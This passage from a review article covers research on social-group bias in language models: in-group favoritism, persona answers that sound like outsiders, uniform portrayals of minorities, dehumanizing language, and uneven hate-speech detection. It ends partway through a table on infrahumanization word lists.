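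*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) provides related evidence from much newer models. Chen assigned models to teams with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, and had them divide ten points between a teammate and a member of the other team. When the model gave up nothing by sharing, the twelve OpenAI models with a clear bias gave their teammate a median of about six points more than the other team's member. When the model could keep points for itself, the difference fell to about two. Chen concludes that models tend to act out their group membership when they give up nothing by doing so.

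In another test, Chen gave 15 OpenAI models made-up records of how the teams had behaved. Favoritism nearly disappeared when the records showed both teams treating each other equally, and it reversed when they showed the model's own team favoring the other side. This fits the idea that models follow whatever behavior they expect from a group member. Rating an emotion also has no consequences for the model, so some of the gap in Hou and colleagues' experiment could come from the same tendency. But sharing points is a different task from judging emotions, and a team called Blue has none of the stereotypes attached to race or religion.

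In Chen's tests, the team label alone produced almost no favoritism in GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, with or without a cost. Current models might therefore also show smaller gaps in emotion ratings, but Chen did not test emotions.

### Whether the predictions would be accurate

Even if the models are predicting human bias, their predictions may be wrong. Hou and colleagues did not ask people to rate the same events under the same conditions, so nobody can check whether White or Black readers would give the same ratings as the personas.

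*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) gives a reason for doubt. Writers rarely state their own identity, so text that mentions a group often comes from outsiders. The researchers asked 3,200 people to answer questions either as themselves or as they imagined a member of another group would, and compared both sets of answers with those of four older models. On questions about what life is like for a group, models answering as a White person were closer to outsiders' imitations than to White people's own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons. Models answering as a person with impaired vision were closer to the imitations in 18 of 24.

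By the same logic, a White persona's ratings may reflect what other people write about White people's prejudices. However, Wang and colleagues did not find this problem in more limited tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive. Rating an emotion from 0 to 100 is closer to those tasks than to describing one's life.

People show some bias of this kind online. In *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026) studied 126,716 comments from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were to blame. Commenters were 3.18 percentage points more likely to side with a poster of their own gender, after the researchers accounted for factors such as topic and length. They were also 2.38 points more likely to express an emotional reaction. The difference in siding with the poster rose to 5.4 points when the commenter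 shared the poster's gender but not that of the other person in the conflict.

These effects are much smaller than the gap in the smaller Llama. The comparison is only suggestive, since the Reddit study covered gender and age, not race, nationality or religion, and it measured what people chose to write. But if human gaps in rating emotions are similarly modest, a difference of 27 points would greatly exaggerate human bias.

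### Answers without a persona

One way to look for a model's own bias is to prompt it without a persona. In *Assessing GPT's Bias Towards Stigmatized Social Groups*, Kashif and Patel (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how they would feel about everyday contact with an American or a North Korean who had bipolar disorder, depression or schizophrenia. The situations included renting the person a room, working with them and having them as a neighbor. The models answered on a scale from 0 (definitely willing) to 3 (definitely unwilling), then on the same scale reversed.

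All three models gave less willing answers on average when the person was North Korean than when the person was American. The gap was 0.17 to 0.40 points on the original scale but 1.03 to 1.80 on the reversed one, mostly because the answers about Americans changed. GPT-4o's average for Americans was 2.23 on the original scale, which leans toward unwilling, and 2.53 on the reversed scale, which leans toward willing. Its average for North Koreans leaned toward unwilling on both. Because reversing the scale changed which way GPT-4o's answers about Americans leaned, its ratings are not a stable measure of its attitude toward any group.

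The study also asked about willingness rather than what the person feels. Every prompt mentioned a mental disorder, so the results cannot show whether disability widens the gap between nationalities, although Kashif and Patel suggest that it does. The study was a small course project, still in progress, and tested models now several generations old.

GPT-4o's explanations also show that the model answers from a point of view even without a persona. When the tenant was North Korean, the model cited cultural differences between itself and the tenant, but it did not do so when the tenant was American. Answering "How would you feel?" requires taking some kind of person's point of view, and GPT-4o seems to have taken one closer to an American's.

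A better test would ask a model with no persona how strongly an Asian person felt an emotion, and then separately ask it to predict how strongly a White reader would say that person felt it during the same events. If only the second rating was low, the model would be predicting other people's bias. If both were low, the model's own estimates would be biased too. Ratings from real readers could show how far each answer was from human judgment.

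## How models describe groups: uniform and dehumanizing portrayals

The experiments described so far asked models for one emotion word or one number. Models also write stories, biographies and summaries about people, and these show what a model mentions when the prompt leaves the content open. Such texts can portray a group as less than fully human in several ways:

- Open dehumanization compares people with something that isn't human. The coding scheme in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) lists animals, vermin, disease or filth, objects or machines, and monsters. The comparison has to target a group, so "Rats spread disease" does not count.
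- Omission of inner life leaves out what people think and feel, for example by listing the jobs a woman has held without mentioning what they meant to her.
- Uniform portrayal makes the members of a group seem much alike, even when every description is flattering.

A text can portray a group as uniform, deny its members an inner life, or liken them to animals without doing the other two. The Buddhist personas, for example, were uniform because they felt compassion in nearly every situation, but the models gave them an inner life and did not liken them to animals.

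### How alike the texts about a group are

Psychologists have found that people who see a group as varied stereotype it less and discriminate against it less. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024) tested whether a model portrays some groups as less varied than others. The study used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in July 2023, to write 52,000 texts of 30 words each about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. There were 500 texts for each group in each of 13 formats, which included biographies, social media profiles, and funny, romantic and tragic stories.

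To compare the texts, the researchers used BERT, an older language model that converts a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meaning and sentence structure tend to get similar lists. A measure called cosine similarity then compares two lists in three steps:

- Multiply the numbers in matching positions and add up the products. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 12 + 12 = 24.
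- Find the length of each list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Both lists have a length of 5.
- Divide the first result by the product of the two lengths. Here that is 24 / 25 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1.

The researchers compared all 124,750 pairs of texts within each set of 500 and standardized the similarity scores so that the overall average was 0 and the standard deviation was 1. For example, in the most similar pair of stories about African American men, each hero lives in a world divided by prejudice, defies stereotypes and inspires others.

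The next table gives the average score for each group. A higher score means that the texts were more alike.

| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Asian Americans | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Hispanic Americans | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| White Americans | −0.21 | −0.21 |

Texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more alike than texts about White Americans. The gap was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans, and all three gaps also appeared with six other similarity measures.

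These differences are modest. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about White Americans roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

The gap between women and men was only 0.037, and nearly all of it came from Hispanic Americans. Lee and colleagues report it as highly significant, but their analysis treats the pairs of texts as independent even though each text appears in 499 pairs, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. On some of the other measures, the gender difference also changed direction among Asian and White Americans.

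### What the similarity scores leave open

GPT-3.5 wrote about hardship more often when the subject belonged to a minority, which partly explains why its texts about minorities were more alike. But Lee and colleagues still found this greater similarity when they compared only texts about hardship, or only texts about other topics.

The group's name could be another cause. If the model often wrote "African American" in stories about that group but seldom wrote "White American" in stories about the other, the repetition alone would make the stories about African Americans more alike. Some researchers remove such words before comparing texts, but Lee and colleagues do not mention doing so. BERT may also contribute, since it too learned from human writing. *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) raises this concern about earlier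 studies.

The experiment also included no human-written texts for comparison. It shows that the model's portrayals of White Americans were more varied, but they may still have been much less varied than White Americans themselves.

Another difference is that seeing a group as uniform seems to depend on the group's status, while infrahumanization depends on whether the perceiver belongs to the group. In the research Lee and colleagues review, members of dominant groups see other groups as more uniform than their own, but members of lower-status groups often see their own group as more uniform. In the Canary Islands experiments, however, the lower-status islanders still attributed more secondary emotions to themselves. A model that portrays minorities as uniform may therefore have learned to do so without also learning to infrahumanize them.

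### Personas that answer like outsiders

Wang and colleagues, discussed earlier under empathy gaps, compared personas' answers with those of real people. They covered 16 identities in the United States and collected 100 answers to each question from every persona. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small open models, all from 2023.

Four models were asked to take on the persona of a group member and say what life is like for that group. Six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons for each persona. In 16 of these, the non-binary persona's answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to what non-binary people wrote. The results were even worse for the White persona.

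The result changed with the topic. The next table gives the figures for two political questions, which made 48 comparisons.

| Persona | Closer to outsiders' imitations |
|---|---|
| Non-binary person | 32 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 27 of 48 |
| Member of Generation Z | 27 of 48 |
| Woman | 26 of 48 |
| White person | 15 of 48 |

When asked to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to fully see images of crowds at the border. A blind person with opinions on immigration has little reason to bring this up, so the answer reads like an outsider's imitation, something a sighted person might write when trying to sound blind.

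When the prompt used a name such as "Darnell Pierre" instead of the label "a Black man," the answers often moved closer to what Black participants had written. Wang and colleagues expected this because a name in a text is usually the author's own, while group labels often appear in text written by people outside the group. Names made less difference for White men and women.

All four models' answers also varied less than people's did, for nearly every group and by nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. When asked about being non-binary, the models repeatedly described the difficulty of having others ignore one's pronouns. The human participants described more varied experiences, including using both "he" and "they."

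Wang and colleagues tried to make the answers more varied by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's on most measures.

This lack of variety is different from the bias that Lee and colleagues measured, since their results suggest that GPT-3.5 portrayed some groups as more uniform than others. Wang and colleagues found less variety for White men as well as for Black women, which shows that models make people in general seem less varied. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) uses the term "mode collapse" for a model's tendency to concentrate on the most common patterns in its training text and lose the rest, which can affect every group.

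### What this means for persona experiments

A model that answers as "a person from Zambia" draws on text that mentions Zambians, much of it by non-Zambians. Its answers are therefore better evidence of how writers portray Zambians than of what Zambians feel.

In experiments that assign the group label to the person feeling the emotion, an outsider's portrayal is a problem only if researchers treat the answers as facts about the group. The gender, religion and nationality experiments tested how models portray groups, which includes portraying them as an outsider would.

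The problem is more serious when the persona is used to rate other people, because a test of infrahumanization needs an in-group's point of view. If a Ukrainian persona in Hou and colleagues' experiment reflects what outsiders suppose Ukrainians think, its ratings of other Ukrainians do not show the in-group's view.

Low variety also affects how to interpret emotion word counts. The gender experiment used only the most probable word for each event, which can turn a slight preference into a complete split. A model might give "anger" a probability of 40% and "sadness" 38% when the persona is a man, and the reverse when it is a woman. It would then always answer "anger" for the man and "sadness" for the woman, although its probabilities barely differ. Recording the probabilities, as Okawa and colleagues did to build their trees, would avoid this.

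These are reasons to be cautious about the results more than reasons to reject them. Wang and colleagues did not ask about emotions, and choosing one emotion for an event resembles the narrower tasks in which their personas did not sound like outsiders. They expect both problems to continue as long as developers train models to predict online text, but they make no claim about models trained on human feedback from the start or on text that identifies its authors.

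Personas defined by personality type, star sign or a few invented facts about someone's life often produced at least as wide a range of answers as personas defined by race or gender. So if adding a demographic label changes a model's answers, that is weak evidence that the model has accurate information about the group.

### Inner life in summaries of life stories

Researchers can study omission by comparing summaries with what the person said. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) used interviews in which 154 Black and White Americans described their lives as the chapters of a book, in about 3,000 words each. The interviews are not public, so the models had not seen them in training. Three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, wrote five summaries of each interview and listed the person's core values.

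The researchers used word lists and other software to measure how the psychological content changed between interview and summary. The models tended to add more emphasis on family and social life for White people than for Black people. They made White men's stories more positive and raised the emphasis on competence most for them, and raised the emphasis on warmth for Black men. These differences fit old stereotypes, but they don't fit a denial of humanity very well, because mechanistic dehumanization would take warmth away from Black men and the models added it.

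Three psychology researchers also read eight of the interviews in full and rated the summaries. They found racial stereotypes only in summaries of Black interviewees. One summary described an interviewee's account of few positive experiences with White people as "hatred for white people." The raters disagreed with the software about warmth, judging both Llama models' summaries of Black interviewees less warm in tone than those of White interviewees, though for one model the difference was tiny.

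In another test, the researchers added a sentence giving the interviewee's race and gender, then checked whether the models listed different values. Each of the three models mentioned self-awareness, personal growth or growth less often when the label was "Black man." The interviews were the same, so differences in what Black men said cannot explain the drop. This is the free-text finding closest to a denial of complex inner life, although self-awareness is not an emotion.

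This result still needs to be replicated. Subbiah and colleagues tested the 20 most common values for four groups in three models, or about 240 comparisons. At the 5% level, a dozen or more would look significant by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for a similar drop in all three models, but the affected values differed between models. The researchers also point out that many of the changes they measured are small.

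The psychology researchers noticed that the models often left out or played down painful events. The summaries of one interview consistently left out a brother's death, and a summary of another mentioned a father's murder without conveying its gravity. One woman talked at length about being sexually abused as a child, but a summary of her interview omitted it, possibly because post-training had taught the model to avoid the subject. These summaries do omit inner life, but eight interviews are too few to show whether models do this more to some groups than to others.

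### An early test with photographs

Psychologists have found that people attribute fewer emotions and thoughts to women in sexualized images. In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) looked for the same pattern in nine versions of CLIP, a type of model that scores how well a caption fits an image.

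The researchers used standardized photographs of ten White women showing anger, sadness or happiness. The women wore a black shirt in some photographs and a black bra in others. For each photograph, the researchers compared the model's scores for captions such as "angry person" with its scores for the same captions without the emotion word. If adding "angry" raised the score more for photographs of women in shirts, the model associated anger more strongly with women in shirts than with women in bras.

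Seven of the nine models showed this effect for anger and five for sadness. For happiness, six showed no significant effect, and one associated it more with the women in bras. Wolfe and colleagues then used a CLIP-based captioning system to write 1,000 captions per photograph. Words for the woman's emotion appeared less than half as often when she wore a bra, and words for anger almost disappeared.

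Anger is a primary emotion, so its loss is closer to treating a person as an object than to infrahumanization. Another, simpler explanation is that a bra is unusual in a portrait, and a caption that mentions it has less room for feelings. The experiment had no photographs of men in similar clothing, so it cannot separate the effect of sexualizing women from the effect of eye-catching clothes in general. The models are also much older than the assistants that now interpret pictures, so the result does not show how current systems behave.

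### Openly dehumanizing text and current models

The evidence on how often current assistants produce openly dehumanizing text in ordinary use is mostly indirect. In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) elicited harmful text, including dehumanizing text, from 23 recent models, which shows that such models can produce it but not how often they do so unprompted. Dehumanizing language is also hard to count because it can be subtle and there are few labelled examples for training detectors, as Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues (2024) write in *Beyond Hate Speech*.

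Studies of milder bias cover recent models better. For *StereoTales*, a project of the testing company Giskard, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write more than 650,000 stories in ten languages. Each prompt gave one fact about the main character, such as a low income, and left the rest to the model. The researchers looked for pairs of characteristics that occurred together at least twice as often as expected by chance.

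Raters in the United Kingdom judged 118 of 784 associations between characters' attributes in the models' stories to be harmful stereotypes. In stories from all 23 models, for example, low-income characters disproportionately had only a basic education. None of the models was free of harmful associations, and the larger ones were not reliably better. The results suggest that current models still give some groups stock life stories. But the study counted facts such as jobs, education and marital status, so it does not show whether the models left out the characters' feelings or used dehumanizing language.

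*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) examines traits closer to those that theories of dehumanization describe. Törnberg had 19 models rate texts that contained names associated with different racial groups. Eighteen models rated texts with Black names as more aggressive. Seventeen rated texts with Asian names as more intelligent, but 18 rated them as less confident and less sociable. The models also consistently rated people from all four minority groups as less self-disciplined.

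Haslam's animalistic form of dehumanization includes denying that others have self-control. The combination of high intelligence and low sociability for Asian names also resembles Anglo-Australians' ratings of ethnic Chinese people, which were high on uniquely human traits and low on human nature traits. Still, rating a group lower on self-discipline is far from comparing it to animals. The ratings also depend on what developers have corrected. When asked whether to hire someone, the models favored applicants with minority names, which Törnberg attributes to overcorrection in post-training.

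Post-training also affects open insults unevenly. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) turned requests for demeaning text from an existing collection into 800 templates and inserted the names of 41 groups into each. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Among religious groups, all three models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Among nationalities, Mexicans were always one of the three groups with the most refusals, while Americans, Canadians and French people had some of the fewest. In one example, a model declined to write stereotypes about Mexicans but listed some for the French.

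Post-training seems to have made models cautious about the names of groups that often face hatred, as with the refusals in the religion experiment. A simple count of dehumanizing output would therefore mislead. It could show more abuse of the French than of Mexicans because the model refuses fewer requests about the French, even if the training text contains far more abuse of Mexicans. Researchers would need to report refusals for each group and examine what the model writes when nobody asks it for an insult.

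## Whose dehumanization models fail to recognize

Language models also judge text that people write, for example when a platform uses them to find posts that break its rules. A model that overlooked dehumanizing language about refugees but caught it for other groups would protect refugees less, even if it never wrote such language itself. Saffari and colleagues looked for such gaps. The July 2025 version of their study tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 mini, Mistral-7B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

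### The task and the examples

A post that calls immigrants rats is dehumanizing because it denies that they are people. Posts that call immigrants stupid or call for beating them up are also hateful, but an insult or a threat doesn't have to deny that they are people.

The labelled examples come from *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020). Twenty trained annotators wrote them to trick a hate speech classifier, later taking inspiration from real hateful content online, although Saffari and colleagues describe them as social media posts. Of the 41,255 texts, 906 have the label "dehumanization." Each text has a label for at most one type of hate, so a threat that also compares people to vermin counts as either a threat or dehumanization, but not both.

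The researchers built two tests, each with all 906 dehumanizing texts and 906 others:

- In the general test, the others were a random mix of 492 harmless texts and 414 hateful ones.
- In the harder test, all the others were hateful. They included 652 cases of derogation (open insults and attacks), 209 of animosity (subtler abuse), 36 threats, and 9 texts supporting hateful people or causes.

They also used three kinds of prompt. The first asked the model to list the groups that a text targeted and decide whether the author dehumanized each one. The second gave five examples of dehumanizing texts and asked the model to answer "blatant," "subtle" or "none." The third also asked for an explanation. None of the prompts defined dehumanization, so the models' answers had to rely on the concept learned in training or on the examples.

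### What the F1 score measures

The main score in the study is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude's best result on the harder test illustrates how F1 is calculated. The published figures imply that Claude flagged 1,151 texts as dehumanizing, and 833 of them had that label, so its precision was 833 / 1,151 = 0.72. It missed 73 of the 906 texts labeled dehumanizing, so its recall was 833 / 906 = 0.92. F1 is then 2 × 0.72 × 0.92 / (0.72 + 0.92) = 0.81.

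A poor model can have a decent F1. Half of the texts in each test are dehumanizing, so a model that flagged every text would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Its accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, would be only 50%. The next table gives both F1 and accuracy for each model's most accurate setting.

| Model | General test: F1 | General test: accuracy | Harder test: F1 | Harder test: accuracy |
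|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.86 | 85% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.71 | 73% | 0.68 | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.73 | 67% | 0.67 | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.59 | 50% | 0.64 | 50% |

Only Claude scored above 0.80. All the models except GPT-4.1 mini, which was already at chance, became less accurate when they had to separate dehumanization from other hate speech.

GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy stayed close to 50% with every prompt, even on the general test, where many of the texts were harmless. But when the researchers had it choose among six labels, including derogation and dehumanization, its precision was 89%, apparently for dehumanization. A fault in how they ran or scored the main tests could explain this odd result better than a lack of ability.

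### Why Claude's score depended on the prompt

Claude flagged about 88% of the other hateful texts as dehumanizing with the first prompt, but only 35% with the five examples. Its accuracy on the harder test was 54% with the first prompt.

The examples may not have helped much. Claude did well only when the researchers counted its "blatant" answers and ignored the "subtle" ones. When they counted both, accuracy fell back to 54%. Claude seems to have used the "subtle" answer for doubtful cases. Using a different set of five examples also lowered its best accuracy from 78% to 71%.

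In its best setting, Claude still flagged 43% of the derogatory texts and 47% of the threats as dehumanizing. The texts it misclassified across the three prompts included an insult telling a group to shut up and stay in the kitchen, and a threat to beat someone up. Claude and Mistral also missed some indirect comparisons, such as a joke that dogs are smarter than members of a certain group.

Whether some of these count as errors depends on the definition of dehumanization. Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier (2024), in *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language*, count a text as dehumanizing even if it only evaluates a group negatively. By that definition, many of the texts Claude wrongly flagged would count as dehumanizing.

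### Errors by target group

Saffari and colleagues examined Claude's and Mistral's errors by group. Mistral most often wrongly labeled texts as dehumanizing when they were about gay men, Chinese people and trans people. Claude made this error for some of the same groups, but less often. Mistral more often missed dehumanization of refugees and South Asians, while Claude more often missed it for immigrants and lesbians.

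These results are weaker evidence of unequal treatment than they appear. In the setting with its highest F1 score, Mistral flagged 74% of all the other hateful texts as dehumanizing, so it over-reported dehumanization in general. Some groups also have very few texts. Gay men and Chinese people are not among the 15 most common targets in the harder test, so each has at most 29 texts. One error therefore changes that group's result by more than three percentage points.

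The researchers report that the errors are statistically significant, but they tested whether each group's true error rate was zero, which even one error rules out. The test does not show that the rates differ between groups.

### Uneven examples

The mix of texts about each group could produce much of the pattern. The researchers divided each group's errors by all the texts about that group. Suppose a model misses 10% of dehumanizing texts and wrongly flags 50% of other hateful texts, whoever the target is. Two invented groups have 40 texts each:

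| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Dehumanizing texts | 30 | 10 |
| Other hateful texts | 10 | 30 |
| Missed, as a share of all texts | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| False alarms, as a share of all texts | 12.5% | 37.5% |

The model treats both groups the same, but it seems to overlook the dehumanization of group A and to be oversensitive about group B.

Judging by the published counts, the real groups seem to differ in this way. Both tests contain the same 906 dehumanizing texts, but the harder test has more than twice as many other hateful texts as the general one. If the number of texts about a group rises sharply from the general test to the harder one, many of that group's texts must express other kinds of hate.

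| Target group | General test | Harder test | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 99 | 187 | 89% |
| Muslims | 68 | 113 | 66% |
| Trans people | 48 | 70 | 46% |
| Gay people | 39 | 56 | 44% |
| South Asians | 36 | 45 | 25% |
| Immigrants | 74 | 89 | 20% |
| Refugees | 57 | 68 | 19% |

The three groups whose dehumanization the models missed have the smallest increases, so a larger share of the texts about them is probably dehumanizing. This gives the models more chances to miss dehumanization and fewer to flag it wrongly. Differences in this share could also explain why F1 was low for women, Muslims and trans people in most of the models, since precision falls when fewer of the texts are dehumanizing. They do not explain everything, because women have the largest increase but are not among the groups the researchers single out for false alarms.

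### The same sentence with a different group

Researchers can remove this problem by changing only the group's name in a sentence. Wang and Song (2026) did this in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* with 421 sentences, each repeated for seven groups. They tested four recent Chinese models on hate speech in general, not dehumanization alone.

Most of the differences in false alarms shrank or disappeared when the models were tested on identical sentences for each group. For example, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless texts about Black people in the full collection, compared with 3.6% or less for other groups. With identical sentences, the gap was 3.6 percentage points. Most of the false alarms involved slurs that members of the group use among themselves, and the full collection includes such texts for only some groups.

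Hy4 Preview missed hate in sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than in the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash did so 4.4 points more often. Hy4 Preview described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but treated the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

Hy4 also missed hate against immigrants 2.9 points more often. When Wang and Song added a definition that listed protected characteristics but not immigration status, the gap grew to 6.7 points, and Hy4's explanations mentioned that immigrants were not on the list. The definition listed sex but did not significantly reduce the gap for women. A model may therefore miss abuse of immigrants partly because it does not classify them as a protected group.

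### Learned associations and subtle attacks

Learned associations are another possible cause. Vidgen and colleagues cite research showing that words such as "gay" appear unusually often in the toxic examples used to train classifiers, which then treat the words themselves as a sign of toxicity. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that Perspective, Google's tool for scoring toxic text, correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but also flagged 508 that were not hateful. One text that the detectors wrongly flagged began "Gay people are awesome." Perspective is a specialized classifier, however, so a chatbot may not make the same mistake.

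People may also attack some groups more openly than others. If writers compare one group to insects but describe another as an invasion, a model will probably detect the first more easily. Assenmacher, Piot and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Explicit*, collected labels for 16,000 English and German posts from Twitter and Reddit, covering both of Haslam's forms of dehumanization. Human annotators agreed moderately on direct comparisons with animals in English (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on indirect forms (0.29), so the labels for subtle attacks are less certain.

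Common toxicity detectors also failed on indirect comparisons that contained no openly negative words. Even models that the team trained on its own data often missed posts that treated women as sexual objects. Further training still helped overall, raising the average F1 of the largest Llama 3.1 model they tested to 0.77.

Nobody has measured how openly each group is attacked in the texts that Saffari and colleagues used, so this explanation is untested. Putting different groups into identical dehumanizing sentences would help test it, but imperfectly. For example, comparing Black people to monkeys has a racist history that the same comparison lacks for many other groups.

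### Results from newer models

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) compared human ratings of social media comments with those of nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models were generally more likely than people to call a comment hate speech but less likely to call it dehumanizing. When a comment swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language, 65% of the people called it dehumanizing, but only two of the nine models did. The researchers think models interpret the most severe terms more literally than people do.

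Older models in the first study made the opposite error, labeling too many hateful texts as dehumanizing. The tasks differ too much to show that models have changed, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that newer models make the same errors.

Across ten questions about each comment, all nine newer models gave hateful ratings more readily than expected when the comment targeted Muslims, and generally less readily when it targeted gay people. The result for gay people does not match the earlier false alarms for gay men, although these ratings cover hatefulness as a whole.

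A fairly small open model can come close to Claude's earlier scores. In *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse*, Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman (2026) gave the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 a definition of dehumanization and tested it on 100 posts. It found 30 of the 33 dehumanizing posts and wrongly flagged 12 others, for an F1 of 0.80. The paper does not report errors by target group.

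The persona a model adopts can also affect how accurately it judges hate speech. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge hate speech against six minority groups, either as a member of the targeted group or as an outsider. With a simple persona, the model was more accurate as a group member for all six groups. As in the experiment on emotion intensity, the model's judgment depended on whether the perceiver and the target shared a group.

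### Consequences for moderation and training data

For moderation, missed cases are the more direct concern because they could leave dehumanizing posts about the affected group online. The false alarms in the harder test matter less, since every text in it was hateful. A platform that removes all hate speech would remove an insult to gay men whether the model labeled it derogation or dehumanization. The wrong label matters if the platform punishes dehumanization more severely, or if researchers use the labels to compare how often people dehumanize different groups.

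False alarms on harmless posts are more serious, and they would make up a larger share of flagged posts in practice than in a balanced test. Gerard and colleagues found dehumanization in only about 0.3% to 0.6% of posts about the 2024 US election on each of three platforms. If 50 of 10,000 posts are dehumanizing, a model that catches 92% of them will find 46. If it also flags 1% of the other posts, it will add about 100 false alarms, so more than two thirds of the posts it flags will be harmless or hateful in some other way.

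Models are especially likely to mislabel posts that quote abuse to reject it. Wang and Song found that MiniMax M3.1 Flash labelled 27 of 173 such texts as hateful, and Assenmacher and colleagues saw similar mistakes with indirect dehumanization.

A developer who used a model to filter training text would face the same errors. Missed cases would leave dehumanizing descriptions of some groups in the text the next model learns from. The filter could also remove harmless text about other groups, including people's replies to abuse aimed at them. Before using the filter, a developer could test it on sentences that differ only in the group named, then check a sample of what it removes and keeps for each group.

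## Whether the results show a denial of human emotions

Language models attribute different emotions to different social groups, and sometimes attribute weaker or less varied emotions to some of them. Such a difference counts as infrahumanization only if it affects the emotions that people regard as uniquely human and does not come simply from liking one group better. Psychologists disagree about whether their experiments on people meet the second condition, and this dispute is also relevant to designing tests of language models.

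### Kind emotions and human emotions

Infrahumanization researchers have long used guilt and remorse to answer the objection that they are only measuring favoritism. Participants attribute more of these emotions to their own group than to other groups, even though the emotions are unpleasant.

*Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution* (Enock, Tipper and Over, 2021) argued that this reasoning overlooks how others judge an emotion. Guilt is unpleasant to feel, but people think better of a wrongdoer who feels it. Schadenfreude is pleasure at someone else's misfortune, so it feels good but is unkind.

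The researchers therefore separated an emotion's valence (how good or bad it feels) from its sociality (how kind or unkind it seems), calling kind emotions prosocial and unkind ones antisocial. In a preliminary survey, 60 people rated 54 emotion words on both scales and on how uniquely human each emotion is. They rated guilt, remorse, resignation and melancholy, all common negative secondary emotions in this research, as unpleasant but not antisocial. A preference for the in-group might therefore lead someone to attribute more remorse to it, just as it might lead them to attribute more hope.

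The team then ran 13 preregistered experiments with 130 participants each, or 1,690 in total. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly typical members of their own group and of an out-group feel each of 16 emotions. In one experiment, Christians rated Muslims. In others, the out-group was convicted criminals, child molesters, opponents of vaccination, people who ignored the social distancing rules of April 2020, or people who deny climate change.

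The first six experiments used the traditional kinds of words, and the results partly matched the theory. Participants rated four of the six out-groups lower on uniquely human emotions, both positive and negative. However, they also rated those groups lower on some emotions that humans share with animals, which the theory does not predict.

The next six studies kept the same groups but added antisocial emotions, such as arrogance, contempt and scorn. Participants in all six attributed more prosocial emotions to their own group and more uniquely human antisocial emotions to the out-group. They rated climate change deniers and people who ignored distancing rules higher than their own group on uniquely human emotions overall, which is the reverse of infrahumanization.

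In the last experiment, participants guessed the number of dots in a series of pictures and were then told they were "spatial-estimators" or "object-estimators." The labels were arbitrary, so the groups had no history or stereotypes. Participants still attributed more emotions like hope to their own group and more emotions like contempt to the other.

All 13 experiments also included the Ascent of Man scale, and participants placed every out-group lower on it than their own group. People can therefore openly rate a group as less evolved while attributing many uniquely human emotions to it. Enock and colleagues did not test groups based on gender, race or nationality, which most of the model experiments did. They also used only four words for each kind of emotion.

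### How many earlier studies have the same problem

Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?*, checked the word lists from 152 studies in 84 papers. For this, 600 people rated 250 emotion words on humanness, valence or prosociality, with 200 people per scale. In 121 of the studies (79.6%), the secondary emotions were more prosocial than the primary ones. This confound was present in 21 of the 22 studies in the ten most cited papers, including the first two Canary Islands studies.

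This count somewhat favors the critics, because a study that used both positive and negative words could count as flawed even if the problem affected only one of the two sets. But the flaw is not inherent to uniquely human emotions. Across all 250 words, humanness correlated slightly negatively with prosociality (−0.13), so researchers could have found plenty of unkind secondary emotions to include.

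To see how much word choice matters, Bunce and colleagues asked 140 right-wing British Christians to rate Christians and Muslims using two lists of emotions from earlier research. The secondary emotions were much more prosocial than the primary ones in the unmatched list, but about equally prosocial in the matched list.

| Word list | Emotions | Rating of Christians | Rating of Muslims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
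| Unmatched | Secondary | 70.2 | 60.6 | 9.6 |
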